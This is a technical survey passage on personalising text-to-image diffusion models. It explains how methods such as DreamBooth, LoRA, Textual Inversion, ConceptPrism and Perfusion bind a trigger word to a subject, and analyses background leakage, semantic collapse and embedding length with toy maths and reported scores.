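Since values carry what a token adds to the picture, one might expect teaching a model a new dog to change the values but hardly change the keys. *Textual Localization* (2024) reports results that fit this expectation, with the value matrices changing more than the key and query matrices across six subjects.

Studies differ on whether to train the keys. In *Textual Localization*, training keys and values together gave the best or second-best result on most measures. *ConceptSplit* (2025) compares training only the keys, only the values or both, finds noisy attention maps whenever the keys change, and therefore trains only the values. *Textual Localization* used an additional guidance term during training, which may have prevented this noise. Textual Inversion can also disturb the attention map, even though it changes no weights, because the new embedding passes through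 the key matrix.

Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *TokenStream*, restrict the change further. They work with Wan2.1, a video model that still has separate cross-attention layers, and apply a small adapter to the values of the subject's own tokens and to nothing else:

$$V_i=\begin{cases}(W_v+\Delta W_v)\,e_i & \text{if token } i \text{ belongs to the subject}\\ W_v\,e_i & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

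Here $e_i$ is the text vector of token $i$. The user writes an ordinary word or phrase, such as "dog" or "toy car", instead of an invented trigger word. The software marks which positions receive the adapter, so another "dog" in the same sentence can remain an ordinary dog. One subject takes about four minutes to train and 5.6 megabytes to store. On prompts with two or three subjects, the smaller version of Wan2.1 scored 0.467 for identity with this method, against 0.422 for DreamBooth and 0.347 for Textual Inversion. Part of the gain may come from a second component, which takes the scene layout from the unmodified model during the first 20 of 50 steps. Still, the result shows that a binding can work when it is confined to a few positions and to values alone.

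### Low-rank additions

Most users train LoRA adapters, which do not have this restriction. The common DreamBooth version adds a low-rank product $BA$ to the weights of every linear layer in the U-Net, so the binding can spread over the whole image network, although each layer can change in only a few directions. Koh and colleagues also train the trigger's embedding, so the binding is stored partly in that embedding and partly in the adapter.

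An adapter's rank sets how much each layer can store. *Not All Layers Are Created Equal* compares ranks from 8 to 512 on SDXL and finds that higher ranks improve likeness to the subject but weaken the match with the prompt. At ranks 8 and 64, a yellow clock and a backpack often came out in the wrong colour. At rank 512, the requested background was sometimes missing. The rank needed also varied between layers and subjects. When training set the rank separately for each layer, a 0.40-gigabyte adapter scored nearly as well as a 2.8-gigabyte one.

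The trade-off may not hold everywhere. When He, Cai and colleagues placed their subjects in new settings such as snow or a garden, increasing the rank from 4 to 8 raised CLIP-T from 0.256 to 0.266 and lowered CLIP-I from 0.826 to 0.811, the reverse of the pattern on SDXL. This exception is based on only 75 pictures per method and two neighbouring ranks.

### Why a change for one prompt reaches another

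All methods that change shared weights have a common difficulty, which the toy example below illustrates with invented vectors.

Take a single linear layer that turns a prompt vector $c$ into the output $Wc$, and suppose that the correct output for the training picture is $y$. With the loss $\tfrac12\lVert Wc-y\rVert^2$, one gradient step of size $\eta$ changes the weights by

$$\Delta W=\eta\,(y-Wc)\,c^{T}$$

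For another prompt vector $c'$, the output then changes by

$$\Delta W\,c'=\eta\,(y-Wc)\,(c\cdot c')$$

This points in the same direction as the change for $c$ itself. Its size relative to that change is

$$\frac{c\cdot c'}{c\cdot c}$$

Let $c$ be the sum of two perpendicular unit vectors, one for "sks" and one for "dog", so that $c\cdot c=2$. The prompt "dog" alone has $c\cdot c'=1$, so it receives half the change that "sks dog" does, even though no training caption contained "dog" without "sks". A word with an overlap of 0.3 with "sks" and none with "dog" receives 0.3/2 = 0.15 of the change, and a word perpendicular to both is unchanged. More training steps on the same caption do not alter these proportions, because each step adds a multiple of the same $c^{T}$.

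A LoRA adapter can blur the separation further. In the usual setup, $A$ starts with random numbers and $B$ with zeros, so the first step changes only $B$, and the proportion becomes

$$\frac{(Ac)\cdot(Ac')}{(Ac)\cdot(Ac)}$$

At rank 8, $A$ compresses each prompt vector to eight numbers, and perpendicular vectors usually do not stay perpendicular. If the entries of $A$ are independent normal random numbers, an unrelated word whose vector has length one receives a change of about 0.2 on average, in either direction, whereas it would receive none with the full matrix. Later steps also adjust $A$, so this describes only the start of training.

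In a real model, unlike in the toy case, a cross-attention layer receives a separate vector for each token instead of one sum, and every position contributes an update to its matrices. Context gives "dog" a different vector after "sks" than on its own, which reduces the overlap. Nonlinear layers break the exact proportions, as do common optimisers, which rescale the step for each weight. Even so, Kumari and colleagues saw a similar effect in a real model, which drew something like the gate when asked for "a moon" after training on "moongate" without extra pictures.

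### The start token

In the toy case, the change carries over fully from one prompt to another when both have the same vector. In Stable Diffusion, the start token before the first word has the same vector in every prompt, and adapters appear to make heavy use of it.

Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *TARA*, examined which tokens a DreamBooth-style LoRA adapter acts on in Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL. For each token, they averaged the size of the adapter's contribution to the keys and values in the cross-attention layers. The contribution was concentrated on the start token, and the adapter had little influence on the rare token, even though this is the trigger word meant to recall the subject.

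An adapter's effect on the picture depends on both the size of its output and how much attention the token receives. Ren, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-image Diffusion Models through Cross Attention*, studied Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 500 ordinary prompts and found that the start token received more than 80% of cross-attention at every step, averaged over the network. A change to the start token's value therefore counts at least four times as much as the same change to all 76 other positions together.

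In the base model, this attention does little harm. CLIP's encoder is causal, so the start token cannot contain anything from the prompt. *Towards Understanding the Working Mechanism of Text-to-Image Diffusion Model* concludes that the start token mainly adjusts how much weight is left for the other tokens. After fine-tuning, however, the start token seems to carry part of the subject.

A plausible reason is that every caption begins with the same start token. In the original training, that token could not help to distinguish a dog from a bridge. In personalisation, every photograph shows the same subject, so tying the dog to the start token reduces the loss just as much as tying it to "sks". Ren and colleagues found the opposite pattern for pictures that Stable Diffusion had memorised in its original training. Attention moved away from the start token to particular words or to the end tokens,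 which differ between captions.

These findings suggest that part of the learned change is present even when the prompt lacks the trigger, though Peng and colleagues did not test this. If the text encoder is frozen, the start token's vector $x_0$ is the same in every prompt. With an adapter loaded, its key and value come from $(W+BA)x_0$, so they are also the same in every prompt. "A bowl of fruit" therefore gets the same altered key and value for the start token as "a sks dog". Fine-tuning the encoder as well would not prevent this, because all prompts would still share the new $x_0$.

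How visible the change is in a picture of a bowl of fruit depends on the queries from the image and on the later layers. The trigger word must also still contribute something, or an adapter would draw its subject for every prompt. One could test the inference by generating pictures from prompts without the trigger, first with the full adapter and then with its output at the start token set to zero.

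Peng and colleagues see no significant problem when a user loads one adapter to draw one concept, but they are concerned about several adapters competing for the same position. Their remedy is a mask that makes each adapter act only on its own trigger word. On SDXL, the mask barely reduced likeness for a single subject (a DINO score of 0.533, against 0.535 without it). The start token is therefore a convenient but unnecessary place for the binding.

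He, Cai and colleagues provide some support for the wider concern. They gave their models 56 prompts for ordinary things without any trigger, and report that the LoRA adapter remained active and could shift the pictures towards the training subjects. They give examples but no scores, and Stable Diffusion 3.5 has a different design, so their evidence does not show that the start token is the cause. In their own method, the software searches the prompt for the exact trigger and adds nothing if it is missing, so the base model's output is unchanged.

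### Models with T5 or language-model encoders

Peng and colleagues measured only models that rely on CLIP, and it is unclear how far their findings apply to newer ones. Stable Diffusion 3.5 still includes the vector for CLIP's start token in its text input, but joint attention changes the text vectors in each block, so this vector is the same for every prompt only until the first block has processed it. An encoder built on a causal language model would also give any fixed opening tokens the same vectors in every prompt. If the image network receives those vectors, an adapter could use them in a similar way, though this is also an inference.

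More is known about which blocks of these networks carry a concept. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied PixArt-α (which uses T5), SANA (which uses a small language model) and FLUX. They multiplied attention weights by values to calculate how much the tokens of a name such as "the Batman" contributed to the image in each block, then ranked the blocks by that contribution. To check the ranking, they gave the highest-ranked blocks a neutral prompt, with "a character" in place of "the Batman", and gave the other blocks the original prompt. If Batman disappeared from the image, this showed that the highest-ranked blocks had carried the concept.

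The location depended on the model and the concept. SANA concentrated its knowledge in a few blocks, while PixArt-α spread it more widely. In PixArt-α, replacing the prompt in four of 28 blocks was enough to remove the style of about 80% of the artists tested, but removing Van Gogh's style took around twelve. In FLUX, copyrighted characters, celebrities and landmarks were more concentrated than animals. The ranking is a good approximation. When Zarei and colleagues tried every run of six adjacent blocks in PixArt-α, the best run lowered a style score by 0.081, compared with 0.070 for the six blocks chosen by their ranking.

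These findings concern concepts the model already had, and fine-tuning might store a new one elsewhere. To test this, Zarei and colleagues ran DreamBooth on PixArt-α and let it change only the nine blocks that mattered most for the subject's class, such as "dog". This beat training all 28 blocks on every measure they used: the match with the prompt, general image quality, and how well related things such as huskies and golden retrievers kept their own appearance. A well-chosen third of the blocks is thus enough to hold a binding. However, their "identity score" covers the related breeds, so the results show less damage to other concepts more clearly than a closer likeness to the subject.

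He, Cai and colleagues tested the text encoders separately in Stable Diffusion 3.5. Their method freezes the model and stores a subject as a set of learned vectors, which it adds to the internal states at the trigger's positions. With vectors only in the three text encoders, the DINOv2 score for five subjects was 0.613. Adding vectors in three of the image network's blocks raised it to 0.761, and using seven blocks raised it to 0.807, but using eight gave only 0.735. This suggests that a binding confined to the text encoders misses much of a subject's appearance. However, each additional block also adds trainable parameters, so the test does not separate the effect of location from that of capacity.

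Diffusion transformers can also store the link outside attention, in modulation, the step where each block scales and shifts the channels of the internal signal. In Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX, the scale and shift values depend on the noise level and on a summary vector of the whole prompt. *TokenVerse* (2025) learns a separate offset to this modulation for every word in a picture's caption, so that each word can represent its own part of what the picture shows.

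Adapters for FLUX usually change the weights for both text and image tokens. *CopyCat* (2026) removes the part that acts on text tokens in the blocks where the two have separate weights, and reports better likeness while matching the prompt about as well. But its subjects come from reference pictures supplied with each request, so it has no trigger word to learn. It is still an open question whether an adapter that depends on a trigger word could also leave out these text weights.

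## When the trigger word absorbs the background, or other words absorb the concept

Suppose a user fine-tunes a model on five photographs of a toy robot, all taken on the same blue cloth, so that "sks" refers to the robot. The model can link parts of these pictures to the wrong words in two opposite ways. It may link "sks" to both the robot and the cloth, so that "a sks toy on a beach" produces an image with blue cloth spread on the sand. Or, if the captions contain many other words, such as "a sks toy, red, plastic, round eyes, blue cloth", it may spread the robot's appearance across all of them. "Sks" alone then produces a poor likeness, and "red plastic" in an unrelated prompt may bring back part of the robot.

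The linear layer from the previous section, with its invented vectors, shows how the two errors are connected. If "sks", "toy" and "blue cloth" are perpendicular unit vectors and the caption is "sks toy", the prompt "sks toy" receives everything the layer learns from the photographs, including the cloth. If the caption also includes "blue cloth", the layer learns little about the cloth, because the base model already draws one when the text mentions it, and most of the remaining error concerns the robot. But the change made by training is now split among three terms instead of two, so the prompt "sks toy" receives 2/3 of it, and "sks" alone receives 1/3 instead of 1/2.

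Adding a word to the caption therefore helps keep what that word describes out of the trigger, but the word also absorbs part of the subject. If the subject were split evenly across a ten-word caption, "sks" would receive only a tenth of it. The loss should be smaller when the captions differ, because "sks" appears in all of them and most other words appear in only a few.

### Failures with the shortest captions

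DreamBooth's short captions don't describe the background. Ruiz and colleagues show that when a prompt resembled the setting of the training photographs, the model sometimes overfitted and produced pictures much like them. For the robot, "a sks toy on a table" would therefore be a risky prompt.

The scene in the prompt could also alter the subject. A backpack, for example, changed colour from one setting to another. In other cases the model failed to draw the requested setting, as with a prompt for the International Space Station. Ruiz and colleagues suggest that the base model may have had a weak prior for such places, or that this kind of subject may rarely have appeared there in its training data. They don't report how often any of these failures occurred. Their prior preservation loss, which adds ordinary pictures of the class to the training, reduced overfitting to the original surroundings.

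### Naming what should stay out

If the trigger absorbs whatever the caption leaves out, the obvious remedy is a longer caption. Kim, Park and Rhee (2024), in *Selectively Informative Description can Reduce Undesired Embedding Entanglements in Text-to-Image Personalization*, tested which details to include. They list five unwanted things that a trigger tends to absorb: the background, a nearby object, an object attached to the subject (such as blueberries in a bowl), the subject's pose and, when the trigger is meant for a style, the content of the pictures. Their captions, which GPT-4 writes from the photographs, describe the unwanted elements in detail but give only the class noun for the subject.

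To score the results, Kim, Park and Rhee use a segmentation program to separate the subject from the background in each training photograph. Likeness is the average CLIP similarity between the generated pictures and the cut-out subject. Freedom from the old surroundings is one minus the similarity between the generated pictures and the background. The table gives the scores from Kim, Park and Rhee for four types of caption, with made-up examples for the robot.

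| Example caption | Match with the prompt | Likeness | Freedom from the surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| a sks toy | 0.290 | 0.686 | 0.299 |
| a sks toy on a cloth | 0.311 | 0.685 | 0.342 |
| a sks toy on a creased blue cotton cloth | 0.317 | 0.686 | 0.352 |
| a red plastic sks toy with round eyes on a creased blue cotton cloth | 0.325 | 0.659 | 0.348 |

Naming the surroundings produced about four fifths of the improvement in the last column, and the extra detail added a little more. In the linear layer, these words also take a share of the subject, but likeness hardly changed, so that share was too small for this measure to detect. Describing the subject itself did reduce likeness. If the caption includes "red plastic", those words can account for part of the robot's look, and a later prompt without them loses that part.

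Human judges saw the same pattern when comparing ordinary DreamBooth with DreamBooth using the new captions. Each of the 130 judges assessed pictures of ten subjects. They preferred the new captions for keeping out unwanted elements (69% to 11%) and for matching the prompt (60% to 8%). They were nearly evenly split on likeness, at 41% to 36%, with the rest undecided.

The captioning program's mistakes suggest that a detail named in the caption can leave the trigger, while an omitted detail tends to stay, though the evidence is only three individual examples. When GPT-4 described the label on a jar, the label disappeared from the generated jars. When it mistook a toy cat's tail for a walking stick and mentioned it in the caption, the generated toys had no tail. In the third example, a dog had its mouth open in the training pictures, but the captions did not mention its expression. The model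 could not change the expression on request until Kim, Park and Rhee added a description of the open mouth and hanging tongue.

Fixing the problem at other stages worked less well in their examples. A negative prompt, which tells the model what to avoid during generation, did not reliably remove a green couch that the trigger had absorbed. Cutting the subject out before training removed the background but made it hard to generate new poses or detailed scenes, possibly because the cut-outs had plain black backgrounds. Cutting the blueberries out of the bowl also left odd artefacts. Ordinary DreamBooth did well too when the training photographs showed the subject in varied surroundings, so detailed captions matter most for collections without that variety, such as the five robot photographs.

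Detailed captions are still used. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) instructs a captioning model to begin with the trigger word and class noun, use the trigger exactly once, and write 20 to 45 words about visible factors that vary across the images. This would usually keep the subject's fixed features out of the caption, as Kim, Park and Rhee recommend. But a captioning model that followed the instruction literally would also omit the blue cloth, which "sks" is most likely to absorb because it is the same in all five photographs.

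### Comparing the photographs with each other

A caption can keep a detail out of the trigger word only if somebody has noticed the detail and can describe it. *ConceptPrism* (Kim, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) instead has the model find the subject by comparing the photographs. It trains a target token $\tau$, which all the photographs share, and a residual token $\rho_i$ for each photograph $i$, using the caption "$\tau$ with $\rho_i$". If the robot stands in sunlight in one photograph and in shade in another, the residual tokens should capture the lighting and the target token should capture the robot.

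The usual training loss is not enough to produce this division, because each residual token could simply memorise its whole photograph and leave nothing for the target. The method therefore adds an exclusion loss:

$$L_{\text{rec}}=\mathbb{E}\left[w_t\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(i)},t,c(\tau\text{ with }\rho_i))\rVert_2^2\right]$$

$$L_{\text{excl}}=\mathbb{E}_{j\neq i}\left[w_t\lVert \epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(j)},t,c(\rho_i))-\epsilon_\theta(z_t^{(j)},t,\varnothing)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

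$$L=L_{\text{rec}}+\beta L_{\text{excl}}$$

Here $w_t$ is a weight that depends on the noise level, $\varnothing$ is an empty prompt, and $\beta$ is normally 0.05. The exclusion loss applies the residual token of photograph $i$ to a different photograph $j$ and penalises any effect on the noise prediction. A residual token that contained the robot would raise this loss, because it would help to denoise the other photographs, which also show the robot. The target token therefore has to contain the robot for the model to reconstruct the photographs.

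The formula comes from the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. *ConceptPrism* compares the model's denoising step with the residual token to the same step with an empty prompt. Both steps are normal distributions with the same variance, so their divergence depends only on the distance between their means, which reduces to the difference between the two noise predictions.

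The first 200 training steps update only the tokens. The target token starts from random values and needs no class noun, while each residual token starts from a description of its photograph. The tokens then stay fixed while a LoRA adapter learns the subject's finer details over about 120 steps, with both kinds of token still in the captions. After training, the user includes the target token in prompts and leaves out the residual tokens.

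Kim, Kwon and colleagues tested the method on Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 30 subjects and 3,000 generated pictures per method. They removed the background from the training photographs before scoring, so copying the cloth would not count as likeness. This also makes their scores much lower than the DINO scores in earlier sections.

| Method | CLIP-T | DINO | CLIP-I |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model, no training | 0.377 | 0.167 | 0.320 |
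| DreamBooth with LoRA | 0.313 | 0.182 | 0.331 |
| Custom Diffusion | 0.357 | 0.178 | 0.341 |
| ConceptPrism | 0.357 | 0.210 | 0.353 |

The DINO score rose almost three times as much over the base model as DreamBooth's did (0.043 against 0.015), and prompt fidelity fell less. However, the reported spread of the scores is about 0.03, as large as most of the gaps between methods, and Kim, Kwon and colleagues chose each method's number of training steps by visual quality. The ranking is therefore less certain than it appears from scores given to three decimal places.

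Both errors of attribution appear in tests of the separate parts. With the target token alone, CLIP-T was 0.345 and DINO 0.197. Adding residual tokens without the exclusion loss raised CLIP-T to 0.358 but lowered DINO to 0.183, because the trigger lost some of the subject along with some of the unwanted scenery. Adding the exclusion loss raised DINO to 0.207 and left CLIP-T at 0.354. Making that loss ten times as strong reduced CLIP-T to 0.347. According to *ConceptPrism*, the residual tokens then become almost empty, and the details of individual photographs return to the target token.

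However, comparing photographs can't separate things that always appear together. When every training picture showed a dog against an orange background, the target token absorbed the orange as well. The five robot photographs would cause the same problem, since the blue cloth appears in all of them. In the dog example, adding one picture with a different background fixed the problem. Kim, Kwon and colleagues demonstrate this for only one subject, but it follows from how the exclusion loss works, because once a photograph without the orange exists, the residual tokens can account for the difference.

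### Dropping the words that accompany the trigger

Koh and colleagues address the opposite problem, that a trigger word alone often fails to recall its concept. Their captions are lists of tags, and a prompt for the esports player Faker includes "asian", "black hair", "glasses" and more than a dozen others. When such tags appear with the trigger in most captions, the model can associate much of Faker's face with them instead. Their remedy, Frequency-Aware Dropout, randomly deletes words from the captions during training, and deletes a word more often the more regularly it appears with the trigger.

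For each word $w$, let $r(w)$ be the share of the captions with the trigger that also contain $w$. The probability of dropping the word is

$$p_{\text{drop}}(w)=p_{\min}+(p_{\max}-p_{\min})\,\sigma\big(\alpha[r(w)-c]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. The constant $c$ sets where the rise is steepest, and $\alpha$ sets how steep it is. The method never drops the trigger word. For Stable Diffusion, Koh and colleagues set $p_{\min}$ to 0.35 and $p_{\max}$ to 1, but they give no values for $\alpha$ and $c$. With $\alpha=10$ and $c=0.5$, chosen here only as an illustration, a tag in every caption has $r=1$ and a drop probability of 0.35 + 0.65 × 0.993, or nearly 100%. A tag in one caption out of five has a probability of about 38%.

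One version of the method applies these probabilities throughout training. Another multiplies them by a factor that grows with the training step $i$, so that the model can first learn the concept from complete captions:

$$p_{\text{step}}(i)=\begin{cases}0 & i<i_w\\ 1-e^{-\kappa s} & i_w\le i<i_f\\ 1 & i\ge i_f\end{cases}\qquad s=\frac{i-i_w}{i_f-i_w}$$

Dropping begins at step $i_w$ and reaches full strength at $i_f$, and $\kappa$ controls how quickly it rises. The formula runs from 0 to 1, but the settings Koh and colleagues list for Stable Diffusion run from 0.1 to 0.8. Under those settings, even a tag that appears in every caption would be kept about a fifth of the time at the end of training.

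Koh and colleagues trained adapters for four public figures and two cartoon characters, with 50 pictures of each, on Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, FLUX and Qwen-Image. They replaced SDXL with a model derived from it for the cartoon characters. They call their baseline "Normal Dropout", although it drops no words. The table gives the DINO scores on FLUX.

| Concept | No words dropped | Constant dropping | Scheduled dropping |
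|---|---|---|---|
| Faker | 0.675 | 0.664 | 0.714 |
| Keanu Reeves | 0.670 | 0.674 | 0.702 |
| Gen Hoshino | 0.695 | 0.722 | 0.772 |
| MrBeast | 0.667 | 0.682 | 0.715 |
| Pikachu | 0.806 | 0.827 | 0.837 |
| Pochacco | 0.841 | 0.849 | 0.829 |

Scheduled dropping improved results for five of the six concepts on FLUX and made Pochacco's slightly worse. The other results were weaker. GPT-4.1's likeness ratings on FLUX rose for four concepts but fell for Keanu Reeves and MrBeast. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, the largest gain in DINO score was 0.013, and Gen Hoshino's score fell slightly.

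The scheduled results for Qwen-Image are unusable. For four of the six concepts, their DINO scores match those for FLUX to four decimal places, and the image-quality scores differ by no more than 0.04 on values above 100. Two such different models are unlikely to produce such similar numbers independently, so a copying error seems likely. The results for constant dropping on Qwen-Image do not have this problem, and they show lower DINO scores for four of the six concepts.

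A more direct test is to generate pictures without the trigger word. If training has tied the concept to that word, likeness should fall sharply. Koh and colleagues report that it does, but most of their scores barely change. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with scheduled dropping, leaving out the trigger changed Faker's DINO score from 0.910 to 0.906. The clearest drop was for Pochacco on the SDXL-based model, where a measure of character likeness fell from 0.930 to 0.771, compared with a fall from 0.900 to 0.834 in the baseline. Pikachu showed a similar but smaller effect. The method therefore seems to strengthen the binding for two cartoon characters on one model, but elsewhere the adapter still draws the concept when the prompt omits the trigger.

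The experiments also do not show whether word frequency matters. Even the rarest tags have a drop probability of at least 35% before the schedule reduces it, and Koh and colleagues do not compare their method with dropping all words at the same rate. Reversing the schedule, so that dropping starts heavy and becomes lighter, worked about as well in most cases. The improvement may come just from training on shorter captions some of the time.

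### Whether the two remedies conflict

Kim, Park and Rhee add words to captions to keep things out of the trigger, and Koh and colleagues remove words to put things into it, but both advise leaving out words that describe the subject. Tags such as "black hair" and "glasses" are frequent because they describe the person, and dropping them brings the caption closer to one that gives only the class noun. When Kim, Park and Rhee described the subject, likeness fell from 0.686 to 0.659, which supports this advice.

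They differ on surroundings that never change. In the robot photographs, "red plastic" and "blue cloth" would appear in all five captions, so both have $r=1$. A rule based only on frequency can't separate the plastic, which belongs to the robot, from the cloth, which doesn't. It would drop both, and the cloth would again have no words of its own. Koh and colleagues largely avoided constant backgrounds by choosing pictures with varied ones, so their results don't show how the method handles them.

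Their DINO scores might not have revealed the problem anyway, because the scores cover the whole picture. In an example from Kim, Park and Rhee, a picture of the wrong dog in a familiar landscape scored higher on whole-image similarity than one of the right dog in a new setting. He, Cai and colleagues reduce this risk by also scoring against photographs from other times and conditions, which the model has not seen in training.

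In *Decoupled Guidance*, Kim, Shin and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing what happens when every other word is removed from the training prompt. They train a few learned tokens with only the start and end tokens around them, to keep the subject from becoming tied to words about its context. To generate a picture, they run the model once with these tokens for the subject and once with an ordinary prompt such as "a dog in the snow" for the scene, then combine the two results. Backgrounds from the training photographs still leaked into the new scenes, even though the training prompts contained no words about the background.

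Kim, Shin and colleagues address this with a mask that limits the learned tokens to the subject's region and the ordinary prompt to the rest. They make the mask by inverting the model's attention map for a token that mostly attends to the background. On Stable Diffusion 2.1, the mask raised CLIP-T from 0.2995 to 0.3034 and DINO, measured on the subject alone, from 0.790 to 0.802. They did not train the same tokens with captions that describe the backgrounds. Their experiment therefore shows that the background remains when all the words are gone, but not how much of it a good caption would have removed.

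A combined method could drop words for the subject's features and always keep those for its surroundings. None of these studies tests this, and a person or captioning model would have to sort the words into the two groups. Adding a sixth photograph, with the robot on a wooden table, may be easier. It would give ConceptPrism the contrast it needs, and its caption could name a different surface. But it would do little for Frequency-Aware Dropout, because "blue cloth" would still appear in five of the six captions. With the illustrative constants above, the phrase's drop probability would fall only from nearly 100% to 98%.

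## When the trigger word overrides the rest of the prompt

A trigger that has absorbed a blue cloth adds something unrequested to the picture, but a trigger can also make the model leave out things the prompt asks for. *Mitigating Semantic Collapsing Problem in Generative Personalization with Test-Time Embedding Adjustment* (Bui, Vu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "a photo of V* wearing glasses and playing guitar", where V* is the trigger word for a particular man. In this failure, called semantic collapse, the trained model may draw roughly what it would draw for "a photo of V*", a good portrait without a guitar.

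Semantic collapse affects prompts that contain the trigger, unlike language drift, in which the class noun comes to mean the subject, so that "a man" produces the subject even without the trigger. Collapse can occur without drift. For example, Textual Inversion leaves prompts without the trigger unchanged, but the image for "V* playing guitar" can still lack a guitar.

Collapse can also affect other people in the scene. *Adaptive Subspace Projection for Generative Personalization* (Nguyen, Bui and colleagues, 2026) reports that with prompts such as "a sks man handshaking with a man", the second man often takes on the first one's facial features. This happened even when training had left the embedding of "man" unchanged.

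### How the context fades during training

To follow the collapse as it develops, Bui and colleagues asked a language model for 200 varied sentences containing the word "man". In one a man waits for a bus in heavy rain, and in another he climbs Mount Everest. They then replaced "man" with a trigger that they were training on 16 photographs of the actor Henry Cavill, and encoded both versions of every sentence at regular points in the training. If $p_i$ is the encoded sentence with the trigger and $q_i$ the same sentence with "man", two of their measures are

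$$d(P,Q)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\lVert p_i-q_i\rVert^2\qquad\qquad d(P,P)=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lVert p_i-p_j\rVert^2$$

The first rose steadily, so the trigger moved away from the meaning of "man", as expected for a word that has to represent one particular man. More surprisingly, the second fell, which means that the sentences about the bus and the mountain became more alike. They also moved closer to a set of 200 plain prompts such as "a portrait of a V*". The text encoder was therefore passing on less and less of what distinguished one sentence from another.

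Bui and colleagues generated 100 pictures for each prompt and used CLIP to score the context, such as "holding a cat", separately from the man in the training photographs. As training went on, the pictures looked more like the photographs but matched the context less, for both Textual Inversion and DreamBooth. With "a photo of a V* wearing glasses and writing in a red notebook", the man became easier to recognise and the notebook harder to make out.

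Some of this dominance is useful. Early in training, the same kind of prompt can produce a picture that shows mostly the notebook and little of the man. A stronger trigger then corrects the balance and makes the picture match the word "man" better. The right strength depends on the prompt, so no fixed setting works for every prompt.

Stopping training early does not fully solve the problem either. Kumari and colleagues tracked Textual Inversion and found that, throughout training, its images matched the prompt much less closely than those from their own method.

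### Embeddings that grow too long

A possible cause is the large norm, or length, of the learned embedding. Kim, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Directional Textual Inversion for Personalized Text-to-Image Generation*, report that ordinary tokens in CLIP's vocabulary have a norm of about 0.4, while Textual Inversion often produces embeddings with norms above 20. The training loss does not limit this growth.

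A token's meaning lies mostly in the direction of its embedding. Kim and colleagues found that the nearest neighbours of "apple" by angle were "apples", "fruit", "peach", "pear" and "egg". By straight-line distance, which also depends on the embedding's length, the neighbours were unrelated entries such as "altrin" and "heartnews". Although length carries little of the meaning, extra length interferes with how the text encoder adds context.

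The encoder is a stack of blocks. Each block computes a correction from a normalised copy of the vector, meaning one rescaled to a fixed length, and adds the correction to the original:

$$x^{(\ell+1)}=x^{(\ell)}+F_\ell\big(\text{Norm}(x^{(\ell)})\big)$$

In CLIP, the starting vector is $x^{(0)}=mv+p$, where $m$ is the embedding's norm, $v$ its direction and $p$ a vector that marks the token's position in the prompt. Normalising removes the overall scale, so

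$$\text{Norm}(mv+p)=\text{Norm}\left(v+\frac{p}{m}\right)$$

Raising $m$ from 0.4 to 20 makes the position term 50 times smaller relative to the direction, so the blocks receive almost no information about the trigger's position in the sentence.

Length also limits how far context can turn the vector. Because each block works on a normalised copy, its correction has a maximum size $B_\ell$, however long the vector is. Adding a small correction to a very long vector hardly changes its direction. If $S$ is the sum of the $B_\ell$ over all blocks and the starting norm is greater than $S$, the total turn satisfies

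$$\angle\big(x^{(0)},x^{(L)}\big)\le\frac{\pi}{2}\cdot\frac{S}{\lVert x^{(0)}\rVert-S}$$

Suppose $S=5$. A starting norm of 20 gives $(\pi/2)\times 5/15=0.52$ radians, so all the blocks together can turn the vector by at most about 30 degrees. With a norm of 100, the limit is about 5 degrees. An ordinary token's vector, with a norm of 0.4, is shorter than $S$, so the formula sets no limit and context can turn the vector in any direction.

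Kim and colleagues tested both effects. For position, they trained a small classifier to read a token's place in the prompt from the normalised vector. The classifier was right every time for ordinary tokens, but its accuracy fell quickly when they lengthened an embedding beyond its natural scale, and was close to zero for Textual Inversion's embeddings. Because the classifier had learned from ordinary tokens, some of the failures may have come from unfamiliar inputs. A network trained to read a very faint position signal could still use it.

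The average angle between each block's input and output was 21.33 degrees for Textual Inversion and 33.52 degrees for embeddings of normal length trained with the paper's own method. The long Textual Inversion embeddings turned about a third less, as the bound predicts, but they still turned substantially. Over twelve blocks, the number in the smaller of SDXL's two text encoders, 21.33 degrees per block would add up to 256 degrees, which exceeds the 180-degree maximum angle between two vectors. The proof of the bound adds up the turns in this way, so for these embeddings the bound must be too loose to rule out any direction.

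These effects don't fully explain the missing guitar. Both concern the trigger's own vector, whereas "guitar" has a vector of its own. Other tokens can't respond directly to the length of the trigger's vector, because each block normalises the vectors before its attention layer compares them. They could be affected by a trigger whose normalised vector stays much the same in every block and absorbs little from the rest of the sentence, but Kim and colleagues argue for this effect without measuring it.

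### Attention that leaves too little for other words

Tewel, Gal and colleagues (2023) gave an earlier explanation, based on the image network, in *Key-Locked Rank One Editing for Text-to-Image Personalization*. They examined a word that Textual Inversion had taught to mean a certain dog. Its attention map, which shows where in the picture the word acts, covered the whole image instead of just the dog.

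The softmax in cross-attention explains why this harms the other words. Suppose that five words match a position in the image equally well, with scores of 0, so that each receives 20% of the weight. If training changes the trigger's key so that its score rises to 3, its weight becomes $e^3/(e^3+4)$, or 83%, and each other word is left with about 4%. A trigger whose key matches every position this well would crowd out "guitar" even where the guitar should appear. (These numbers are made up and leave out the start token, which takes most of the attention in practice.)

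In an example from *AlignIT* with a cat, a ball and a garden, the attention map for the learned cat was in the right place, but the maps for "ball" and "garden" had changed. *AttnDreamBooth* (2024) also reports misplaced attention for other tokens after Textual Inversion. A trigger can therefore take attention away from other words, or change their keys through the text encoder so that they no longer match the right parts of the image.

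Tewel and colleagues propose a remedy called Perfusion, which fixes the trigger's key instead of training it. They set it to the key computed for the class noun, such as "teddy" for a particular teddy bear, a step called key locking. Training changes only the value, which carries appearance, and the trigger word's embedding. The new bear should then take up about as much of the picture as any other teddy bear.

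Simply swapping the key at the trigger's position would not be enough, because the text encoder has already mixed the trigger into the vectors of other words. Perfusion therefore changes how the key and value matrices treat any vector $e$ that contains part of the trigger:

$$h=We_{\perp}+o_*\,\sigma\left(\frac{s(e)-\beta}{\tau}\right)$$

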